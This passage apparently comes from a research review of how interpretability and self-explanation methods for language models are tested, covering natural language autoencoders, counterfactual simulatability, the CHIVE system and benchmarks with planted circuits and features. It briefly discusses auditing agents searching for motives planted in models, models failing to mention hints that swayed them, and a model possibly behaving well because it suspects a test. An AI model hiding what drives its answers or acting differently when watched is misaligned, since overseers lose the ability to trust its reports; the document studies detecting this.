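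The successful edits provide a better objection. If changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changes the model's answers, the word seems to describe something real. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the answer, but point out that this was established by the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also suggest making such edits a routine test. Researchers would edit a claim about what a state does, steer the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, and check whether its behavior changes as the claim implies. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction at all, the score doesn't support the claim, which should remain a hypothesis.

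They also want researchers to separate the parts of a description that identify a state from the parts that explain it, and to publish the rate of false claims about the input next to the FVE. They suggest treating that rate as a minimum for the rate of false claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check. This seems sensible, although nobody has shown that the two rates are related.

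### A reward that reflects more than the average

Two groups have tried to fix the training itself. Lek and colleagues start from a limitation of the reconstruction error. A description usually fits many activations, and the reconstructor has to give a single answer for all of them. If the activations that fit description z have the average μ(z), the smallest expected error for an answer of length 1 is

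2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

so a description can rule out many activations and earn nothing for it if the average stays the same.

Their example has four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. Without a description, the best guess is the average, zero, which gives an expected error of 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the expected error is still 2.

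Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, an equal mix of signal and random noise, is (0.5, 0.5). From the noisy copy alone, right and up are equally likely, and the best estimate is about (0.30, 0.30), with a squared error of 0.58. If the description is "horizontal", the best estimate becomes (0.61, 0) and the error drops to 0.15. The verbalizer's reward adds up such errors over many noise levels.

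| Subject model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard / Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard / Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard / Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% / 71.9% | 79.7% / 80.3% | 1.63 / 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% / 60.8% | 84.2% / 83.8% | 1.38 / 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% / 72.8% | 77.5% / 78.4% | 1.50 / 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for classification and contained fewer false claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the new reward mainly prevented the increase that standard training causes. The reason the reward helped is also unclear. The argument about averages explains how the reward can detect more information, but not why that information should be expressed in true sentences. Lek and colleagues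 acknowledge that the reward may still favor unsupported wording and that some differences between the runs were unrelated to the reward.

### Training the subject model to be readable

Dingeto changes the subject model instead. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that read chosen facts from the model's activations during training. The model then minimizes

L = L_text + w · L_facts

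where L_text is its usual error in predicting text, L_facts is the classifiers' error, and w sets their weight. In the story models, new verbalizers trained afterwards stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, the private codes disappeared, and the models' text prediction barely suffered.

Results on Pythia-160M were more modest. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep a record of which had appeared recently. New probes could read this record very well. When the verbalizer named a word, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. Many of the words it named wrongly still affected the reconstruction, so something like the private codes remained. Dingeto concludes that people should trust a probe over the verbalizer's prose and use the probe to check its claims.

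A deliberate attack on the descriptions supports this advice. Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. Choosing them this way removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would have caused. A probe on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

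RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, whereas the descriptions of the Russian replies were valuable because nobody had known what to look for. Most of the added readability also disappeared after 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. And a fact that is easy to read may play no part in the model's behavior. When Dingeto swapped the activations that held the chosen facts, the output hardly changed.

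### Themes that recur

For existing autoencoders, Anthropic recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur. They described each of the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier ones.

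However, a mistake can also recur across neighboring descriptions, because the same verbalizer produces them from activations that share most of their context. The evidence for the rule also comes only from claims about the input. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction score comes from "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt". The themes of such a summary would recur from token to token and usually be true, but a reader would learn no more about the model from them than from the prompt.

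The rule is most useful when the prompt does not explain a recurring theme, such as "Russian" before any mention of vodka. When auditing agents tried to find a motive that researchers had planted in a model, they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with access to such descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them. The leads can therefore be worth following even when most of the details are wrong.

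## Predicting behaviour under changed prompts

An explanation of why a model gave an answer usually implies how the model would answer similar questions, so researchers can test the explanation without looking inside the model. An observer reads the explanation and predicts the model's answers to altered inputs. The researchers then run the model on those inputs and count the correct predictions. Explanations that lead to accurate predictions have high counterfactual simulatability.

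### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to free-text explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that a BLT contains pork and that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not.

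For each explanation, language models wrote about ten related questions, and human readers judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none and computed

precision = (1 / |C|) · Σ 1[ h(x′) = o(x′) ]

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

C is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. α measures how similar two questions in C are, so an explanation is more general if it implies answers to a wider variety of questions. If an explanation implies answers to five questions and four of them match the model's actual answers, its precision is 0.8.

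On yes/no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%. But the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so if the related questions were equally hard, an explanation containing only true facts about the world could have led readers to the model's answer almost as often. The test does detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

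People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were barely correlated with precision (0.012), although different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. This was early evidence that training models to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

A wrong prediction doesn't always mean the explanation is flawed. Suppose a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but wrongly treats pigs as herbivores. A reader would expect it to say that pigs can use chopsticks, but the model would say no without contradicting itself. In open-ended tasks, many different outputs can also fit the same explanation, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) has the observer infer a set of possible outputs and measures precision as how often the real output falls within it. It counts only inputs for which the explanation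 narrows the possibilities, because otherwise the vaguest explanation would score highest.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answer simply by stating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), using an older version of the test in which the observer predicts the answer to the same input that the explanation is about. Their observer, a small language model, predicted the answer from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If it could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking the answer.

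Leaking is normal. By this measure, about 85% of human-written explanations in one dataset leaked the answer, and about 97% in another. Hase and colleagues therefore did not discard these explanations but scored the two groups separately:

LAS = ½ · (G_leaking + G_other)

where G is how much the explanation raises the observer's accuracy, compared with the input alone, within each group. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The average gain over all 100 is 17 points, but the adjusted score is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points.

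With explanations from one tested model, the observer's accuracy was 99.97%, but the score after correcting for leakage was only 4.34 points. Leakage was the strongest predictor of how highly people rated an explanation, so human ratings can't be relied on to catch it.

Changing the input prevents the simplest kind of leak, because restating the old answer doesn't reveal the new one. But explanations can still leak answers in other ways, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) showed for text classifiers. Observers read examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output on new texts. In some tests the researchers replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that observers would have to rely on what they had read. Explanations that linked "Class_0" to the word "surgeon" scored best, above every real explanation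 method, although they contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

### Observers who don't need the explanation

The researchers had hidden the class names because observers can often do the task themselves. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already noted that it is hard to ensure people use an explanation and not their own knowledge of the world. Poché and colleagues measured the effect with language models as observers. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so an observer who always gave the correct class would score 0.5. But on several datasets observers scored above 0.7 with no examples or explanations, so they predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

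Adding explanations changed little. In one test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "scholarship" and "professor". The average score was 0.712 with either method. Telling the observers explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. The observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better, though they might also need them less.

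The usual remedy is to have the observer predict twice, before and after reading the explanation, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also take into account how much room there was for improvement:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalized simulatability gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

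One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs, such as two patient records that differed in at most two features. The models' explanations of their own answers gave gains of 11% to 37% in predicting their behaviour. These explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that explanations can contain information about a model's behaviour, at least for yes/no decisions about short lists of facts.

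However, depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The choice of altered inputs matters as much as the observer. If an edit changes the model's answer in only 10% of cases, an observer who always predicts "no change" is right 90% of the time. If the new question is too different from the original, the observer has to guess what the model knows about an unrelated subject. Mayne and colleagues used real records close to the original for this reason. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, kept only the generated questions on which the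 observer and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer has to rely on the explanation. Accuracy on these questions is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

### CHIVE

Many tests of this kind plant a hint in the prompt and ask whether it changed the answer, so the researchers know the likely cause from the start. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead look for strange behavior in ordinary conversations and then work out what caused it. Their system, CHIVE, has four steps:

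1. The subject model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for recognizing the behavior, which stays the same for all later measurements.
3. An agent makes about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, one at a time, and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model uses the yes/no question to count how often the behavior occurs.
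4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the highly rated investigations.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() · max) + min

Here random() is at least 0 and less than 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat the two arguments as the limits of the range.

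The agent also tested other explanations. Without the rest of the script, Gemma still got the range wrong 93% of the time, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. A comment explaining what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73%. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%, which supports the idea that names suggesting limits mislead the model.

Karvonen and colleagues take their correct answers from measured results rather than from the agent's written explanations, many of which may be partly wrong. They write claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between. The false claims are usually plausible because the agent had thought those edits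 worth trying.

The gap between the thresholds reduces the risk of mislabelling a claim by chance. With 30 responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 13 points. A measured change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though a claim labelled false could occasionally describe a moderate effect. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not reappear in a second test. After this filtering and some balancing of true and false claims, 1,294 of Gemma's 4,433 claims remained.

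### Tools that read activations

The researchers used these claims to test whether interpretability tools help an observer. A strong model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could make up to five calls to one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All three had helped in auditing games, where an agent looks for behaviour that researchers planted in a model.

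None of them helped here. The table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to overturn this result. They varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens the observer could inspect, and the change in AUC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on Gemma's unfiltered claims. No tool helped in any of these tests.

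The explanation tools did influence the observer's predictions. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the observer concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference. It lowered its estimate for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. In other cases a description corrected a wrong guess, and the harmful and helpful effects roughly canceled out.

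The descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never connected them. A judge model found statements that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). It found weaker supporting clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these clues to a prediction based on the conversation alone raised the AUC by 0.001. The conversation apparently already contained most of the information in the descriptions.

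This fits the evidence from reconstruction, where a description can score well by identifying a state without explaining what the state does. It also weakens the argument that descriptions are mainly useful as a source of leads. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had traced a behavior to its cause, including the Russian replies, and gave older Claude models a short account of each behavior. In every case, the cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the accounts, which may have made guessing easier, and an investigator would still have to decide which guess to pursue. But the result suggests that choosing between explanations is often harder than coming up with them.

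### Causes that the test leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to answer their questions, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. The test stands in for cases that cannot be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Failing the test is a bad sign for those cases but does not prove that the tools would fail there, because the relevant cause might be a state that no simple change to the prompt can isolate.

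The test also excludes tools that intervene. An observer who could edit the prompt would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result, and one who could steer the model or swap its activations would come close to that. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the methods best suited to finding causes. The result therefore applies only to tools that read activations without changing them, and better tools of that kind might still succeed. The highest achievable score is also unclear, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

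A successful edit does not explain how the model computes its answer. Renaming "max" and "min" shows that the names affect Gemma's answer, but not which neurons or attention heads are responsible. The researchers use "explanation" only for a claim about behavior that such experiments can test.

### Training models to predict their own responses

A model can also be tested on how well it predicts its own behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name an edit that would change their decision, and larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the models with a rationale made their edits more like those people would choose but less likely to change the decision.

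Training can improve such predictions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a prompt, such as a hint, and trained models to predict how the answer changed. This training could also change the model's behavior, leaving it describing an earlier version of itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations can keep up with such changes. They added a penalty that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. On three tasks, when the training labels no longer matched the model's current behavior, its explanations agreed with the current behavior 79%, 82% and 63% of the time. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better.

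Hase and Potts trained the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In one setting, they added a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and an observer used the reasoning to predict what the model would answer without the hint. If the observer was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence and was trained on the new version. In one example, the user thought that eating a husband's donut was no big deal, and the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it gave the same answer but wrote that it was adjusting its response to match the user's view.

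They scored this setting with

G-mean = √(TPR · (1 − FPR))

where TPR is the share of influential hints that the observer detects, and FPR is the share of harmless hints that it wrongly blames. An observer who always gives the same answer scores 0. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On a logic task, the share of influential hints detected rose from 12% to 87%, while fewer than 3% of harmless ones drew a false alarm.

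On general questions written by a language model, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two gains were measured differently and on different kinds of test items, so they can only be compared roughly. The smaller gain is also less certain, because on two of the four datasets it came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, and an observer who never saw the reasoning improved as well. On a fifth dataset, which tests general knowledge, there was no gain.

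Even with hints, scores improved substantially only for some kinds of hint. One model's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the hint setting and the general questions. The models seem to have learned to report a familiar kind of influence more than to explain their own behaviour.

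CHIVE offers more varied training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims each. Each model read one of its own conversations and answered whether an edit would change its behavior. On new claims, both came within 0.03 of the AUC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. Both also improved on planted hints, which were not in their training data.

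The improvement did not seem to depend on the models having special access to their own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on claims about themselves and each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-explanation, and Mayne and colleagues had found one without training the models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns of the behaviour, which takes more data when the tasks are varied.

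Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they misled strong observers, though they helped weak ones predict the effects of edits. When users gave their own opinion in a moral dispute, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to that opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the verdict and in 82% of the cases where it had not.

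## Planted structure in small and synthetic models

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a system whose correct explanation they chose in advance. They build the system around a particular function, circuit or set of features, run the method without giving it access to this design, and compare the result with what they planted. Dingeto's template stories were one such system. Others range from short computer programs to transformers trained to follow a prescribed mechanism.

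### Functions with known descriptions

The simplest planted systems have only inputs and outputs. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions for explainers to describe. An explainer can run a function on any input but cannot read its code. A thousand of the functions take numbers, a thousand change strings of letters, and the rest imitate parts of a language model.

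Some of these imitate a neuron that responds to one concept. The researchers instructed a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function returns

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are Vicuna's probabilities for the two answers. The planting worked well: words that people had listed for a concept averaged 0.85, and words they had listed for other concepts averaged 0.08.

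In one case the concept was road transport. An agent based on GPT-4 tested words from several subjects, and the function returned 0.98 for "car" and "bus", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and 0.001 for "airplane". The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, which is slightly too broad because it includes trains.

For a numeric function f, the explainer writes its own version g, which passes if

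E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. For strings, the researchers check whether the explainer's code gives exactly the right output on ten test inputs. To score a written description, a judge model reads it and picks the function's real input and output from three candidates, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

Some functions include an exception, such as returning a country's capital unless the country is in South America. Missing the exception may hardly affect the numeric score. For example, if f(x) is |x| except between 10 and 20, where it is 64, a version that ignores the exception has an error of about 0.017. That is far below the limit of 0.1, so the version passes, just as "the word stop" can pass a detection test.

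The GPT-4 agent succeeded on 33% of numeric functions. On string functions, it succeeded 23% of the time when the researchers scored its code and 82% when they scored its description. The functions were the same, so most of that gap is probably because the judge's task is easier, and a vague description can often pass it.

The agent scored 56% on concepts. Its score rose to 89% when it started with ten example words, two of them relevant, but GPT-4 scored the same using only the examples, without running experiments. The agent's main difficulty was evidently finding a word that activated the function. It tended to begin with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times*. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

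### Programs compiled into weights

A description can correctly state what a function returns but misstate how a network computes it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that the mechanism is planted as well. Their main example is computing what fraction of the tokens so far were "x", the same task that Khan and colleagues gave to agents.

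The compiler splits the program into single operations and lists the values each can produce. It turns operations on one token into feed-forward blocks and operations that combine several tokens into attention heads. It then assigns these parts to layers and reserves a separate direction in the activations for each variable.

The finished network represents each token with 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the token is "x", and one holds the fraction. On the input "x a c x", the first feed-forward block produces 1, 0, 0, 1. The attention head in the next layer averages these into 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and the other two layers do nothing.

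Lindner and colleagues proposed using such networks as ground truth for testing explanation methods, but left the testing to others. They compressed the networks into fewer dimensions and found that the compressed networks dropped unneeded features and stored the less important ones in overlapping directions.

Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, its variables never overlap, and the task uses only a small part of the activations. A method could therefore find the circuit just by looking for nonzero components, a strategy that would be useless in an ordinary network.

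### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the networks in *InterpBench* more realistic by training them. They assigned each part of a compiled program to an attention head or feed-forward block in a new transformer, which also had spare heads. During training, they made the same interchange intervention in the program and the transformer and penalized any difference between their outputs.

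The spare components can still affect the answer. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and outputs the sum of three parts, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Only A belongs to the planned circuit. On an input of 1, the network outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping in A's value from an input of 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as planned. But swapping in only B's value from that input gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B should not affect the output.

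Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, the middle term in

total = Σ ℓ(A(b, V ← s), N(b, L ← s)) + w · Σ ℓ(y, N(b, U ← s)) + Σ ℓ(y, N(b))

Here ℓ measures the error and y is the correct output for the base input b. The first term compares the program A with the network N after a planned swap, the second penalizes changes caused by swapping a component U outside the circuit, and the third penalizes wrong answers when nothing is swapped. Components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, and the second term doesn't constrain them on inputs unlike those used in training.

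The collection has 86 networks, including one with a simplified version of the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John". The researchers trained the 16 main ones until every swap in a validation set had the planned effect. The extra penalty left components outside the circuit with very little effect on the output, where some had large effects without it. The distribution of weights was also much closer to an ordinary trained network's than a compiled network's was.

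They then ran five methods for finding circuits and checked the components each one selected against the planted circuit. A method that removes unimportant connections one at a time clearly beat one that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison without planted circuits had been much less clear. A fast method that estimates each connection's effect did poorly, but a refined version was competitive with the best. These scores measure how well a method identifies the components of a circuit, and Gupta and colleagues say that their networks are not suitable for testing written descriptions of what a component does.

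### Synthetic activations with known features

To test sparse autoencoders, researchers can leave out the network and generate the activations themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, build each activation as

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of planted feature i, cᵢ is its strength, and b is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 features but only 768 numbers per activation, so the directions have to overlap. About 34 features are active at a time. Many of them form trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

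The autoencoders learn 4,096 features from these activations without seeing the planted ones. One score is

MCC = (1/m) · Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

The sum runs over m pairs, each matching a learned direction w with a different planted direction d, and the pairs are chosen to make the sum as large as possible. For example, suppose one learned direction has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with planted features A and B, and another has cosines of 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing the first with A and the second with B gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while swapping them gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A learned feature can have the right direction but be active at the wrong times, so a second score is the F1 of each learned feature as a classifier for its closest planted feature.

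The best autoencoder design recovered the features with an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders did not fully separate it.

A design called matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the planted directions overlap more, the design's reconstructions improved while its MCC and F1 fell, apparently because the design had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

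### Good reconstruction with few true features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. The researchers planted 3,200 random directions in 100-dimensional activations, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

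When all planted features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, learned a direction with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 planted features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK allows exactly k active features on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The researchers think this strict limit gave TopK less freedom to learn a different solution.

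In a more realistic version, the rarest features were active on about 3 inputs in a million and the most common on about 6 in 100. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all activity, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

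### Random dictionaries on a real model

Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used a trained one, Gemma-2-2B, and restricted what its autoencoders could learn. In one version, the directions used for reconstruction stayed random. In another, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the weights that determine when features are active stayed random.

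They compared these with a fully trained autoencoder on several common tests. One test measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Another measures whether editing features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

| BatchTopK autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept identification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
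| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a detection test of written descriptions, the fully trained version averaged 0.90 and the version that stayed near its random initialization averaged 0.88. Half of the test passages were chosen at random from those with no activation, which makes it easy for broad labels to score well.

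Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the restricted versions match the trained ones. In their significance tests on two models, the trained autoencoders did better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on concept identification, and 20 of 30 on editing.

The version that came closest was also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it has learned, which is a strong resemblance in 2,304 dimensions. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, the cosine with the learned feature can reach only about 0.3, yet the autoencoder still scored 0.64 on concept identification and 0.68 on editing. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

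### Checking the benchmarks

Researchers can also use planted features to check which tests are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on the synthetic activations and measured their true quality by MCC and F1. Chanin then computed common benchmark scores for the same autoencoders, using planted features in place of concepts from text, to see whether better autoencoders scored higher.

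In one benchmark, probing, a small classifier has to identify a concept from a few features. Another, spurious correlation removal, starts with a biased classifier, such as one that learned to recognize doctors from data in which every doctor was a man. Researchers remove the features most associated with being male and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they remove the features that matter most to one classifier, such as one for nurses, and check whether classifiers for other professions still work.

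The table gives the rank correlation of each benchmark with MCC. Probing used 1, 4 or 16 features, and the other two tests removed 10, 100 or 500.

| Benchmark | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations of planted features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

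Probing scores followed true quality fairly well but did not separate good autoencoders well. With 16 features and single planted features as targets, nearly all of them scored above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The other two tests did much worse. At the usual setting of 10 features, targeted probe perturbation scores had no relation to MCC. Spurious correlation removal looked reasonable at that setting, but a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built directly from the planted features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. On a real model, scores on both tests fell at that setting as training went on.

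This method cannot check the scores for written descriptions, because the planted features have no text to describe. Chanin instead damaged an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b in a known way by shuffling its reconstruction directions among the features. The description score stayed at 0.79, while a score for causal editing fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The description test depends only on when features are active, so it could not detect that every feature now had the wrong effect.

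### How a planted answer can mislead

The results depend on how researchers generate the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so the settings are partly guesses. When Chanin changed them, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough because each new version had only five trained autoencoders. Still, a researcher who tried only one version could have endorsed or rejected the test depending on which version it was.

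Rankings can change even with the same generator. Matryoshka recovered features best among the designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, but it came last of four when Korznikov and colleagues used the same synthetic data with their own training settings and a slightly different recovery score. Someone who develops a method on one benchmark could easily tune it to that benchmark's settings and score without making it better at explaining real models.

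A method can also lose points for a correct answer that the researchers didn't plan. If researchers plant "golden retriever" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of equal strength, an autoencoder might learn one feature that is active on golden retrievers and adds both directions. This is a sensible way to represent the animal, but the feature's cosine similarity with either planted direction is only 0.71. Circuits have the same problem. Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit in a compiled network depended on the kind of ablation.

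Success may not carry over to trained models either. TopK did far better than the other designs on synthetic data, including the data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but tests on Gemma showed no sign of this advantage. Restricted versions of TopK came about as close to the fully trained version as restricted versions of other designs did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simplified setting. That conclusion may be too strong, because nobody can count how many of Gemma's true features TopK recovered.

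### Failure on an easy case

These problems mostly affect methods that pass. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their benchmark as a minimum requirement. Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of feature directions, and in the synthetic data this is true by construction. A design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be only partly true.

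Failing an easy test can be more informative than passing it. Suppose 95% of sound methods would pass, and so would 60% of unsound ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is sound by about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), while a failure divides them by 8 (0.40 / 0.05).

The argument works only if the planted case is easier. Korznikov and colleagues say theirs is, because its features are active independently of one another. But its features are also more crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature typically has a cosine of about 0.36 with its closest neighbor, compared with 0.15 in the data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would need a billion features to reach even 0.15.

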